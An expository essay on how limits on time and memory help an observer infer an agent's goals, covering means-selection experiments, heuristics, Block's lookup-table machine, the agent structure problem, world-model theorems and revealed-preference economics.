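Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, consider a person who has several goals and a list of possible activities, each of which achieves some of the goals. The person wants to achieve all the goals with as few activities as possible. This problem is NP-hard, but some instances are easier than others. Each instance can be drawn as a network with a dot for each goal and each activity, and a line from each activity to every goal it achieves. The network's *treewidth*, $w$, measures how far it is from being a tree, which is a connected network without loops. A tree has treewidth 1, while a grid of three dots by three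 has treewidth 3. Instances with low treewidth are easier because the person can choose the means to most goals almost separately, whereas with high treewidth each choice affects many others.

A known algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to $2^w n$ for a network of $n$ dots and treewidth $w$. With 48 dots and a treewidth of 5, that product is 1,536. Doubling the number of dots only doubles it, but raising the treewidth to 14 instead increases it to 786,432. The thesis therefore rules out a theory that people find the best set of activities in every network, but not a theory that they do so in networks of low treewidth.

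This version of the thesis is looser, and applying it takes judgement. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) warns that a fixed-parameter tractable problem may not be efficiently solvable if $f$ grows too fast, but adds that the growth is reasonable for most known problems of this kind. The evidence from psychology is mixed. The handbook chapter *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails and the fixed-parameter version holds. It also describes a case of social reasoning in which how hard people find the task doesn't match how hard it is to compute.

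### Heuristics

One objection is that people don't solve these problems exactly, but use *heuristics*, quick methods that usually give a good answer. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how an ant measures a crack in a rock that might serve as a nest. The ant runs around inside on an irregular path for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail, and then leaves. When it returns, it takes a different path and notes how often it crosses the old trail, which happens more often in a small space. Ants crossed the trail 1.96 times as often in nests with half the area. The ant does no geometry, and most of the record is in the trail rather than in its memory, so tight limits on its time and memory don't count against the explanation that it wants a nest of a certain size.

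Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a heuristic can't explain how people compute an intractable function. By definition, a heuristic for a function $f$ gives a different answer from $f$ on at least some inputs, so it computes another function, $f_H$. A psychologist who says that people compute $f$ by using the heuristic is making incompatible predictions about those inputs. To be consistent, the psychologist should give up $f$ and say that people compute $f_H$.

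If P and NP are different, a fast heuristic for an NP-hard function must go wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it went wrong on only 500, someone could store the right answers to those 500 and use the heuristic for the rest, which would be a fast and exact method. The same argument rules out any finite number of errors. The errors might still not matter in practice, because all of those inputs might be larger than any that people actually meet. Van Rooij and colleagues would accept a theory restricted to the inputs people do meet, provided that the psychologist specifies which inputs those are and has a reason for choosing them.

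They use a similar argument against the idea that heuristics always come close to the right answer. Suppose an answer consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, and the heuristic never gets more than two of them wrong. An agent could check all 1,276 combinations within two changes of the heuristic's answer and pick the best, which would again give it a fast and exact method. So for many NP-hard functions, a fast heuristic must sometimes get many choices wrong. A set of heuristics doesn't solve the problem either. Even if one of them always gave the right answer, the agent would need a fast way to tell which one, and combining that with the heuristics would also give a fast and exact method.

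However, this measures closeness by how many choices differ from the best answer. An observer inferring goals may care more about how much of the goal the agent achieves, and two very different sets of choices can achieve nearly the same amount. Suppose someone can do only five activities and wants to achieve as many goals as possible. If they repeatedly pick the activity that achieves the most remaining goals, they will achieve at least 67% of the maximum. This *greedy* method is fast, although finding the best five is NP-hard. The argument from heuristics is therefore stronger against claims about exactly which choices people make than against claims about roughly how well they do.

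Finding something good enough isn't always quicker than finding the best. Suppose a party host has a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". Finding a guest list that meets all the conditions is NP-hard. Meeting a target number of them is also NP-hard in general, since the host could set the target at all of them. But if no condition offers more than two options, a fast method finds a list that meets them all whenever one exists. If no such list exists, meeting as many conditions as possible is again NP-hard. An observer who rules out an explanation because it requires the best answer should check that settling for a good enough answer is feasible.

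Replacing the planner with a heuristic also makes the goal harder to identify, because the heuristic alone may explain everything the agent does, just as a planner that ignores its reward function would. If Shallow Green always plays the move that leaves it with the most valuable pieces three plies later, its goal could be to win, with pieces as a guide, or just to have those pieces. Both explanations need the same amount of time, so a time limit cannot distinguish between them.

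A useful test is a position in which the program can either give checkmate or capture a queen. It can find both options by looking at all 35 moves, so lack of time wouldn't explain a wrong choice. If the program captures the queen, that counts against the explanation that it wants to win and checks each move for mate. It might still want to win but use a piece count that ignores mate.

### Choosing means to several goals

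A person might have six goals and three possible activities. The first activity achieves goals 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second achieves 1, 2 and 5, and the third achieves 3, 4 and 6. Someone who uses the greedy method starts with the first activity and then needs both of the others, although the second and third together achieve all six goals. An observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that the person enjoys the first activity for its own sake.

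Three activities have only eight possible combinations, so lack of time is unlikely to explain a bad choice among them. With 24 activities, there are about 16.8 million combinations. A computer can check them quickly, but a person checking one per second without stopping would need more than six months.

Reichman and colleagues tested how people cope with problems of this size. They built 20 networks, each with 24 activities and 24 goals. Every activity achieved four goals, and each goal could be achieved by any of four activities, so all the networks had the same number of dots and lines. Only the arrangement of the lines differed, which gave the networks treewidths from 5 to 14. They recruited participants online, assigned each to one network at random, and offered a bonus for good solutions.

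In one experiment, 655 people had to achieve all 24 goals with as few activities as possible. Reichman and colleagues excluded 30 people whose answers didn't achieve every goal. Among the rest, more than 90% of those with the network of treewidth 5 found a best solution, compared with about 30% at treewidth 14. Treewidth accounted for 45% of the variation in success between networks.

In another experiment, 545 people chose five activities to achieve as many goals as they could. Success again fell as treewidth rose, but treewidth accounted for only 20% of the variation. A further 600 people did the original task with familiar goals, such as getting in shape and earning more money. They saw a list of the goals each activity achieved instead of a drawing of the network. Treewidth and success were more strongly correlated in this experiment (−0.76) than in the other two (−0.59 and −0.48).

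Psychologists have often attributed people's failure to achieve their goals to weak motivation or poor self-control. Reichman and colleagues think computational difficulty may also be an important cause. In their three experiments, participants rated their motivation to find the best solution at 7.9, 8.1 and 7.4 on average on a nine-point scale. Motivation was not significantly related to treewidth in the two experiments for which the researchers report the comparison. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that less motivated people got the harder networks.

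The results are better evidence that the structure of the problem matters than that treewidth is the right measure of it. Other features of the networks also predicted success, and in the five-activity task, the number of routes to a best solution predicted it better than treewidth did. Participants almost certainly weren't using the algorithm based on treewidth, because computing treewidth alone took up to 40 hours on a computer cluster for most of the 20 networks. Reichman and colleagues suggest that simple methods such as the greedy one may work better on networks that resemble trees.

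It is also unclear how much time limited people's performance. If they had kept working until they found the best solution, they should have taken longer on the harder networks, but the time they took didn't increase significantly with treewidth in either of the first two experiments. They may have stopped once an answer seemed good enough, in which case they were partly limited by how much effort they were willing to make. In a follow-up task where some goals were worth more than others, only 7% of people found the best five activities, and Reichman and colleagues no longer detected an effect of treewidth.

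The success rates can help an observer judge how likely it is that someone who failed wasn't trying. Suppose that 5% of participants aren't trying and always fail. About 10% of all participants failed on the easiest network, so roughly half of those failures would come from people who weren't trying. About 70% failed on the hardest network, so only about one in 14 of those failures would.

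## Ruling out memorised behaviour

Any behaviour that a goal explains could instead come from a *lookup table*, a stored list of the action to take for every possible input. An agent that uses such a table needs no goal or plan, but from outside it looks exactly like an agent that has both. A memory limit can support the goal explanation, because the table may be too big for the agent to store. Which explanation is true matters for predicting what the agent will do in a situation that nobody prepared it for, though it may not matter to someone who only wants an as-if explanation of the behaviour seen so far.

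### A conversation from a list

The best-known example concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines programmers who list every typed conversation that fits within an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a message, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with that message and types its next line. After each further message, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far.

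This machine would pass an hour-long test, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. Block was writing about intelligence, but his point also applies to goals. If the machine spends the hour consoling a judge who claims to be lonely, an observer might say that it wants to cheer the judge up. Aunt Bertha would want that, but the machine is only matching strings.

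### Counting policies

Suppose an agent receives $n$ bits and answers with one bit. A full table needs an entry for each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. Each entry can be 0 or 1, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible policies. An agent with $p$ bits of program memory can hold at most $2^p$ different programs, each of which gives one policy, so the share of policies it could follow is at most

$$\frac{2^p}{2^{2^n}}=2^{\,p-2^n}.$$

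With $n=10$ bits of input and $p=100$ bits of memory, the table has 1,024 entries and the share is at most one in $2^{924}$, or about one in $10^{278}$. Each entry takes one bit of memory to store, and adding one bit of input doubles the number of entries.

If an agent with 100 bits of memory answers all 1,024 yes-or-no inputs correctly, it isn't storing the answers one by one, so the answers must have some pattern that 100 bits can capture. If the answers had no pattern, an agent that stored 100 of them and guessed the rest would be right about 55% of the time. An ideal code, which spreads its errors over all the answers, could get about two thirds right.

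The count gives no probability that the agent has a goal. A policy of always answering 1 easily fits in 100 bits and involves no goal, and the count doesn't rule out that the same is true of every other policy that fits.

### How long a conversation a table can cover

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that passing the test is still very strong evidence of intelligence if storage has any physical limit. The argument uses the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a questioner puts randomly chosen questions to someone who claims an ability. The chance of being fooled shrinks with each question but never reaches zero.

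Shieber first considers the possibility that an agent passes by luck. Suppose an agent counts as able to converse if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of messages. The judge tries $k$ sequences at random and passes the agent if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. An agent without the ability then has a chance of passing below $e^{-k/16}$. For 1,000 sequences, that is about one in $10^{27}$.

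To handle half of all possible sequences from memory, an agent must store a number of replies that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about $10^{120}$ bits and generously rounds this up to $10^{200}$. English carries only about one bit per letter, because context makes most letters easy to guess, but a table of that size would still run out after about 670 bits, which is 140 words or less than a minute of speech.

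*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates more carefully how long a conversation a store of memorised answers could cover. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 16.7 bits a second, so doubling the store adds only 0.06 seconds. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit from quantum physics), would cover 36.6 seconds. Most of that store would be too far away for a signal to reach it and return before the conversation ends, which lowers the limit to 26.9 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would cover 5.6 seconds.

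An observer who knows how much memory an agent has can use that amount instead of the universe's. By the same arithmetic, a machine with $10^{15}$ bits (125 terabytes) could cover about three seconds of speech, or ten words.

The sampling is the weakest part of the argument. Judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations, and a machine could store replies to the common ones. Random strings of letters wouldn't work as questions, because nearly all are gibberish, and "Sorry?" is a sensible reply to gibberish. The judge needs messages that make sense and that nobody could have prepared for.

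### Adding by the book

The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. Because nobody knows what such a book would have to contain, Levesque (*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, 2009) replaces Chinese with addition. A person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, consults a book, and returns the sum.

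Book A lists the answer to every possible question. It needs $10^{200}$ entries, but by Levesque's figure the universe has only about $10^{100}$ atoms. A book with $10^{20}$ of the answers would be little use, because the chance that it included the answer to a randomly chosen question is one in $10^{180}$.

Book B is a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for working through the list one column at a time from the right, keeping a running total and carrying the surplus to the next column. Levesque argues that a person who follows Book B really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition. Two further books lie in between:

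| Book | Stored sums | Digits of each number handled at once | Lookups, ignoring carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| D | 10,000 | 2 | 100 |
| C | $10^{20}$ | 10 | 20 |
| A | $10^{200}$ | All, for the whole list | 1 |

Levesque counts Books C and D as addition too, since they do what Book B does in a larger number base. He claims that once Book A is ruled out, any remaining method has to break the numbers up and build the answer from pieces, and that people would call this addition however odd it looked. His claim is plausible, but he doesn't prove it, and it depends partly on how broadly one uses the word "addition". The length of the list of numbers to be added also matters. A table for the sum of just two ten-digit numbers has $10^{20}$ entries, which Levesque considered the very limit of what anyone could build in 2009.

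Even if he is right, the argument identifies a computation rather than a goal. The person in the room may be adding for money or out of boredom, and Book B is the same size either way.

### Rivals that take less memory

Block had anticipated the complaint about size. An hour of conversation might contain 100 sentences, and if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences to choose from, that makes $10^{1500}$ conversations. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because his target was a definition of intelligence. Shieber and Levesque both concede this point. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants to explain a particular agent by a table, because the table has to fit in that agent's memory.

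Compression is a more serious difficulty. Block listed several ways to shrink his machine without making it cleverer. The programmers could merge conversations that begin the same way into a tree and store just one reply to each thing the judge might say. They could restrict the test to the 850 words of Basic English. They could also accept imperfect replies, since real people misread questions and get bored.

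The result might combine a few small trees with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. The program looked for keywords such as "father" and answered with stock questions about them. It took about 200 lines of code, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block admitted that tricks only delay the table becoming too large. To rule out such a hybrid, an observer would have to show that the table becomes too large before the test ends, which can't be done by counting full tables.

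Some rival explanations require almost no memory. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. He only has to remember one move at a time, so no realistic memory limit rules out this strategy. Cutting Jones off from the second board would be a better test.

Block also describes a computer that simulates a person's neurons. Its memory needn't grow with the length of the conversation, so it passes Shieber's test, although Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent. Its replies would reflect the goals of the person it simulates, and we can't tell from a memory limit whether it has those goals itself.

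### Table and planner at play

Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). One reads the rules and finds its move by *minimax*, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. The other looks its move up in a table. Under the usual rules, they play identically. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. Shah suggests that goal-directed agents are those whose behaviour in new circumstances can be predicted from a goal.

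A memory limit is unlikely to separate these two players. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most $3^9=19{,}683$ positions. At four bits per move, a table listing a move for every position takes 78,732 bits, which is less than ten kilobytes. Shah commented that the table isn't really that giant. Chess has roughly $10^{44}$ positions, so a memory limit does rule out a full table for chess.

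Changing the rules isn't a perfect test either. A minimax player with the old winning condition built in would keep trying to make three in a row and would lose as badly as the table player, even though it still has a goal. A larger board would be a better test, because the table has no entries for it but a player that searches for three in a row could still play.

### Short descriptions

If an agent has a goal, an observer can often describe its policy briefly, however large its surroundings. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze of 100 by 100 squares. A table that lists one of four directions for each square takes 20,000 bits. A program that searches for the shortest way to the exit might take 5,000 bits, and the same program works in a maze of any size. If the robot has 8,000 bits of program memory and can consult a map on the wall, the observer can rule out the table but not the search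 program.

Without the map, the robot has to store the walls itself, which takes about two bits per square, or 20,000 bits, the same as the table. Search and map together need 25,000 bits, so a robot with 22,000 could hold the table but not the planner. The planner regains its advantage if the robot has many destinations. A table covering every square as a destination would need 200 million bits, while the planner would need only 14 more to record where it was going. So a limit on program memory tends to favour planners when the agent can pursue many goals, and may favour tables when it has only one.

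A short description doesn't prove that an agent has a goal. Few policies have a shorter description than "always take action A". One could argue that an agent following this policy has no goal, because it does nothing to make sure it can keep taking A, and a real goal concerns the world rather than the agent's own output. That may be right, but it adds a condition unrelated to the length of the description.

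A program with a short description can still be large when it runs. Perhaps 50,000 bytes of code can train a chess-playing network with a billion parameters. The code is a short description of the network's play, but a program that repeated the training before every move would be far too slow. An observer of the finished player should therefore count the billion parameters, which leave plenty of room for memorised positions.

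Some AI safety researchers have hoped to use limits on an agent's size to show that any capable agent must have something like a goal. Every policy maximises some reward, if only the reward for following that policy, so maximising a reward doesn't show that an agent has a goal. But most policies have no pattern and could only be stored as tables larger than the universe, so any agent that people can build must follow one of the few policies that have a pattern. One reply in an online discussion of this idea was that someone could build a robot that twitches at random, which would be small enough to build but have no goal.

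The reply works because the robot needs only a source of noise and a one-line program. It would need an enormous table only if it had to repeat the same patternless twitch whenever the same history recurred, and even then a short program that generates random-looking numbers might replace the table.

A size limit also allows goals with exceptions. Naming one of 1,024 possible inputs takes ten bits, so an agent with 100 spare bits could pursue a goal on all but ten inputs and do the opposite on those ten.

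### The agent structure problem

Ruling out the lookup table would be more informative if the only alternative were something like a planner. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about this idea in 2019, asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

Alex Altair, who leads the research group Dovetail, tried to make the question precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). An agent-like structure, in this sense, has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. Altair imagines running every policy $\pi$ for $t$ steps in many different environments, then keeping those that perform well enough and are short enough:

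$$\mathrm{POL}(t,r,n)=\{\pi \mid \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t)\ge r,\ \mathrm{len}(\pi)\le n\}.$$

Here $r$ is the required performance and $n$ is the maximum policy length in bits. The length limit is meant to exclude tables. If an agent receives one bit and returns one bit at each step, a complete table has 16,382 one-bit entries for 13 steps and 32,766 for 14. Setting $n=20{,}000$ therefore excludes complete tables for 14 or more steps. But if the limit is too tight, no policy will perform well, so Altair requires $n$ to be large enough to allow at least one true agent.

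Altair hopes for a result that would score every policy's agent structure from 0, for a table, to 1, for an ideal agent. The length limit, the number of steps and the shortfall from ideal performance would determine the minimum score a surviving policy could have. Ideally, that minimum would approach 1 as the runs got longer and the performance improved.

Nobody has proved anything like this. Altair points out that it isn't even a conjecture yet, because the performance measure and the scale of agent structure still need definitions. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" and claims only that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has an agent-like structure. The part about complete tables is certain because it follows from counting. But a 20,000-bit collection of rules of thumb also passes the filter, and it is still an open question whether planners must eventually outperform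 it. Dovetail would find a negative answer useful too, because it would mean that a system can perform reliably in many environments without the structure that some researchers consider dangerous.

A comment on John Wentworth's post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) offers a possible counterexample. A virus can steer a whole population towards coughing without planning anything. The commenter anticipated the reply that something that plans must have made the virus. Similarly, one could treat evolution as a kind of search and look for the agent-like structure there.

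A weaker version of the claim allows this, because it requires only that agent-like structure exist somewhere in a program's history. It would also cover Block's machine, because the programmers did the thinking. This version is easier to believe than the original, but an observer learns much less from it, because the planner may no longer exist and its goal may not describe what the agent does next.

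Altair suggests testing the agent in more environments if the observer doesn't know how long its program is. Any finite table will fail in some larger set of environments that it has no entries for, while an agent with a planner may cope.

### World models without a memory limit

There is a proof for one part of the agent-like structure, the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues consider a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If so, its policy determines the probability $P$ of each change of state, with an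 error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability. An observer asks the agent to press it 200 times and make the lamp light either at most 120 times or more than 120 times. The agent must show by its first move which it is attempting, and a perfect agent attempts the likelier one. The observer repeats this with other numbers in place of 120, and the point at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of the lamp's probability. For $n=201$ and $P=0.5$, the formula puts the error at no more than 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could.

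Richens and colleagues also prove that this fails for agents that are good only at achieving results on the next step. If an agent always presses the button more likely to light the lamp, its choices show which button that is, but not how likely either button is to work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to partial observability and stochasticity. It also proves that agents less general than those in the original theorem contain enough information for an observer to compute a model of the environment.

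Neither proof requires a memory limit, so neither rules out an agent that looks up its actions in a table. A table with the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the original theorem, because an observer could calculate the environment's probabilities from its entries. "Contains a world model" here means that the information is in the policy, whether or not the agent uses it to plan. Whoever runs the test also chooses the goals, so the theorem doesn't show what the agent would pursue if left alone.

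A memory limit makes the theorem more useful to an observer. With $n=201$, no single policy can be perfect in two environments in which some probability differs by more than 0.1, because the policy would have to imply two incompatible values for that probability. Suppose an environment has 1,000 independent probabilities, each with ten possible values spaced 0.11 apart. There are $10^{1000}$ such environments, and each needs its own policy, so storing the right one takes about 3,322 bits if the environment has no pattern. An agent with 1,000 bits of program memory could be perfect from the start in at most about one in $10^{699}$ of them. An observer can therefore reject the explanation that the agent knows such an environment thoroughly and plans accordingly, unless the probabilities follow a pattern or the agent is reading them from somewhere else.

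## What limits add to choice data

Economists infer goals from records of what people buy and which gambles they take. Some have asked whether knowing that the chooser's time or memory is limited lets an observer rule out more utility functions. The answer depends on how much of the chooser's behaviour the observer sees and what the observer assumes about the rest.

### Two weeks of shopping

A shopper who buys one basket when they could have afforded another *reveals a preference* for the one they bought. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no single utility function explains both purchases, because each basket would have to score higher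 than the other.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that cycles like this one are the only possible evidence against utility maximisation in a finite record of purchases. A cycle can be longer, with each basket revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, as long as at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one chosen over it. If the record contains no such cycle, some utility function that rises with every extra unit explains all the purchases. The condition that utility rises is essential because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant utility function fits any purchases, just as a reward of zero fits any policy.

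Afriat's proof builds the utility function from the record. Suppose the shopper had instead bought six apples and two pears when apples were cheap, and two apples and six pears when pears were cheap. Each basket cost $10 when the other would have cost $14, so there is no cycle. For $a$ apples and $q$ pears, one utility function that fits is

$$U(a,q)=\min(a+2q,\;2a+q).$$

At the first week's prices, $a+2q$ is the cost of the basket, so nothing within the $10 budget can score above 10, which is the score of the basket the shopper bought. The same reasoning applies to the second week with the other formula. In general, a record of $T$ purchases gives $T$ such formulas, and the utility of a basket is the lowest of their values.

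This function is concave, which means roughly that extra units never become more valuable as the shopper gets more. Dziewulski and colleagues' version of the theorem shows that whenever a more-is-better utility function fits a record of purchases, a concave one does too. Concavity therefore doesn't have to be assumed, and the record can't test for it separately.

### An easy utility for every record

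A time limit doesn't refute the idea that shoppers maximise utility, even though finding the basket with the highest utility within a budget is NP-hard in general when goods come in whole units. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* that if any utility function explains a record of purchases, so does one that is easy to maximise. The 2010 working-paper version specifies that this function can be maximised in *strongly polynomial* time, which means that the number of arithmetic steps grows at most polynomially with the number of quantities involved and doesn't depend on how large the prices are.

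If the shopper can buy fractions of a unit, Afriat's own function will do. Maximising the lowest of several linear formulas within a budget is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. For whole units, a different function is easy to maximise, at least if the record contains no cycles of any kind, even among baskets of equal cost:

1. Rank the recorded baskets so that none comes below a basket that was affordable when the shopper bought it.
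2. Score any new basket first by the highest-ranked recorded basket it contains, then by its number of apples, then by its number of pears.

To maximise this score, the shopper goes down the list to the first basket they can afford, buys it, and spends any money left over on apples and then pears. With 1,000 recorded purchases and 100 goods, this takes about 100,000 multiplications. It also reproduces the recorded purchases, because on each occasion the shopper could afford no basket ranked above the one they bought and had no money left over.

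The ranked list and Afriat's function can explain the same purchases and still predict different next purchases. If both fruits cost $1 in a third week and the shopper has $10, Afriat's function predicts five of each. If the basket with six apples is first on the list, the ranked list predicts that basket plus two more apples.

The time limit still rules out some explanations. An observer who claims that a shopper exactly maximises one particular utility function, in every possible budget, may be assuming an infeasible computation. But another utility function that is easy to maximise will fit the same purchases, so the observer can't use the limit to show that the shopper isn't maximising anything. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a short paper on the same result, distinguishes optimising an explicit utility function from behaving in a way that some utility function could explain, which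 can be much easier.

The substitute may be a strange goal, though, and it takes up memory. If each of the 100 quantities needs four bits, the ranked list of 1,000 baskets takes 400,000 bits, and each further purchase adds 400. An agent with 100,000 bits of program memory could not store such a list unless its purchases had a pattern that let the list be compressed. The theorem concerns how the time to choose grows, so it doesn't guarantee a utility function small enough for a given agent's memory.

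### Many gambles at once

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reached a very different result by studying people who make many risky decisions at once. For example, an investor with $k$ options for each of $n$ assets has $k^n$ possible combinations. Thirty decisions with two options each take only 60 entries to describe but give about 1.07 billion combinations.

Camara assumes that the agent satisfies the *expected-utility axioms*. These are conditions of consistency under which an agent chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function over the possible outcomes. The agent must also be able to choose in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Finally, its choices are symmetric, so that it doesn't matter to the agent which asset a given amount of income comes from. If P and NP are different, which 88% of theoretical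 computer scientists believed in a 2018 poll, all this is possible only if the agent's utility function has the form

$$u(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=v(x_1)+v(x_2)+\cdots+v(x_n).$$

An agent with such a utility function can make each decision without looking at the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. Camara also proved a partial converse. If the function has this form and is quick to compute, and the agent is free to make each decision separately, then the agent can find the best combination in polynomial time.

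The theorem excludes many ordinary goals. Most investors presumably care about their total income, not which asset it comes from. Their utility is then a function of $x_1+\cdots+x_n$, which has the required form only if it is linear, and linear utility makes them indifferent to risk. So an investor with limited time who is averse to risk in total income can't exactly maximise expected utility across all menus.

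Choosing several gambles together is hard because the value of one may depend on the others. In Camara's example, someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each of two fruits, they choose between a ticket that wins one piece if a coin lands heads and a ticket that wins one if the same coin lands tails. A heads ticket and a tails ticket together guarantee them a piece to eat, whereas two heads tickets or two tails tickets give them only an even chance. Someone who brackets narrowly, judging each ticket on its own, sees no difference because every ticket wins half the time.

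With more tickets, this becomes the party host's problem of meeting as many conditions as possible. Suppose there are three conditions: Ann or Bob comes, Ann stays away or Carl comes, and Bob or Carl stays away. A wheel has an equal sector for each condition. For each guest, the agent picks either a "comes" ticket or a "stays away" ticket, and a ticket wins one piece of fruit if the wheel stops at a condition it meets. A second piece is worthless, so the chance of eating equals the share of conditions that the guest list meets. Picking "comes" for Ann and Carl and "stays away" for Bob meets all three conditions, so it guarantees the fruit. But a method that quickly found the best tickets for any number of guests and conditions would also quickly solve the host's problem, which is NP-hard.

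Camara proves that some version of this translation works for every symmetric utility function that doesn't split into a sum. If the agent wants to maximise the square of the total, for instance, two tickets that meet the same condition would count for too much. Camara therefore divides each sector into three and adjusts the prizes so that a condition scores about 1.56 on average whether one ticket or both meet it, and 0.67 if neither does.

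Without symmetry, more goals remain possible. Someone's need for sunscreen and winter coats may depend on where they live, but for any given city they can think about the two separately. They can work out what they would buy in each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this *dynamic choice bracketing*, and proves that exact maximisers with limited time must be doing something equivalent. Whether a goal allows it can be checked with a graph that has a dot for each decision and a line between any two that the utility function doesn't separate. Deleting dots and merging neighbouring ones can leave a set of dots that are all linked to each other. For the goal to allow bracketing, the size of the largest set that can be made this way must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the city example it never exceeds two, however many products there are.

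This more general result relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, namely that certain logic problems take exponential time even for a machine given a moderate amount of helpful advice for each problem size.

People do seem to bracket narrowly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68% to 78% of participants as narrow bracketers, depending on the experiment, and 6% to 13% as considering their decisions together. That fits Camara's prediction, but people might also bracket out of habit or because they haven't noticed that the decisions are connected. To test whether computational limits are the reason, an experimenter could increase the number of decisions and see whether participants who had considered them together stop doing so.

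### Why the two results differ

Both results concern agents that can choose quickly in every problem, including those that nobody has observed. They differ in how far the observed behaviour fixes the utility function. A finite record of purchases leaves many candidates, and the observer can always find one that is easy to maximise. Camara's observer knows what the agent would choose from every pair of gambles, which fixes the utility function except for its units and zero point. If that function is hard to maximise, no easy one fits the same choices.

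Camara points out that a quick method can store the best choices for any finite collection of menus. So an observer who sees an investor hedge perfectly across 1,000 menus can't conclude that the investor has solved a hard problem in general.

A single choice can still be informative, but only if the observer makes assumptions that cover all the choices they haven't seen. Suppose two assets each pay $100 or nothing. In one gamble, both pay if a coin lands heads and neither pays if it lands tails. In the other, the first asset pays on heads and the second on tails. An investor with a utility function of Camara's form is indifferent between the gambles, because each asset pays half the time in both. If the investor gives up a cent to get the second gamble, their utility function doesn't have that form. By the theorem, they must then fail to do at least one of three things: treat all assets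 alike, satisfy the axioms in every menu, or always choose in polynomial time.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the investor always picks the best option. *Tractable Choice*, Camara's 2023 overview, answers the objection that computational hardness only concerns the worst case. Suppose a method solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year on the rest. Someone could run it for a minute and settle for a poorer choice if it hasn't finished. They would stay within their time limit but violate the axioms, which require the best choice in every problem. Camara concludes that anyone who dislikes worst-case analysis should relax the definition of rationality. For an observer inferring goals, this person's aim is still a good explanation of almost everything they do. The theorem only rules out maximising the goal exactly, and a person can pursue a goal without doing that.

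The theorem is a result about growth, so it excludes nothing for an investor with only five two-way decisions, who can check all 32 combinations. An observer of one particular machine would have to count its decisions, although Camara considers counting a person's decisions hopeless and unnecessary.

How someone presents the options matters too. Camara imagines a holding company that says its profits will be high if a certain set of towns can be visited by a route of a given length. Working out whether such a route exists is NP-hard. An investor who turns down the shares may want money as much as anyone but be unable to tell whether the offer is good.

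### Doing well without looking consistent

If an agent can't maximise its goal exactly, it may do better by giving up consistency. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the square root of its total winnings. It faces 98 decisions and a wheel with 100 equal sectors. In each decision, it can take a "shared" ticket that pays 1 in the last two sectors, or a "private" ticket that pays 1 in a single sector unique to that decision. If each decision is considered alone, the shared ticket is better because it pays twice as often. But 98 shared tickets all pay together, when each extra win adds little to the square root.

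A greedy agent goes through the decisions in order and picks whichever ticket adds most to what it already holds. It takes one shared ticket and then only private ones, which in this case is the best possible combination. The table compares the two methods for wheels of different sizes:

| Decisions | Average score, each decision taken separately | Average score, greedy | Separate as a share of greedy |
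|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 63% |
| 98 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 20% |
| 9,998 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2% |

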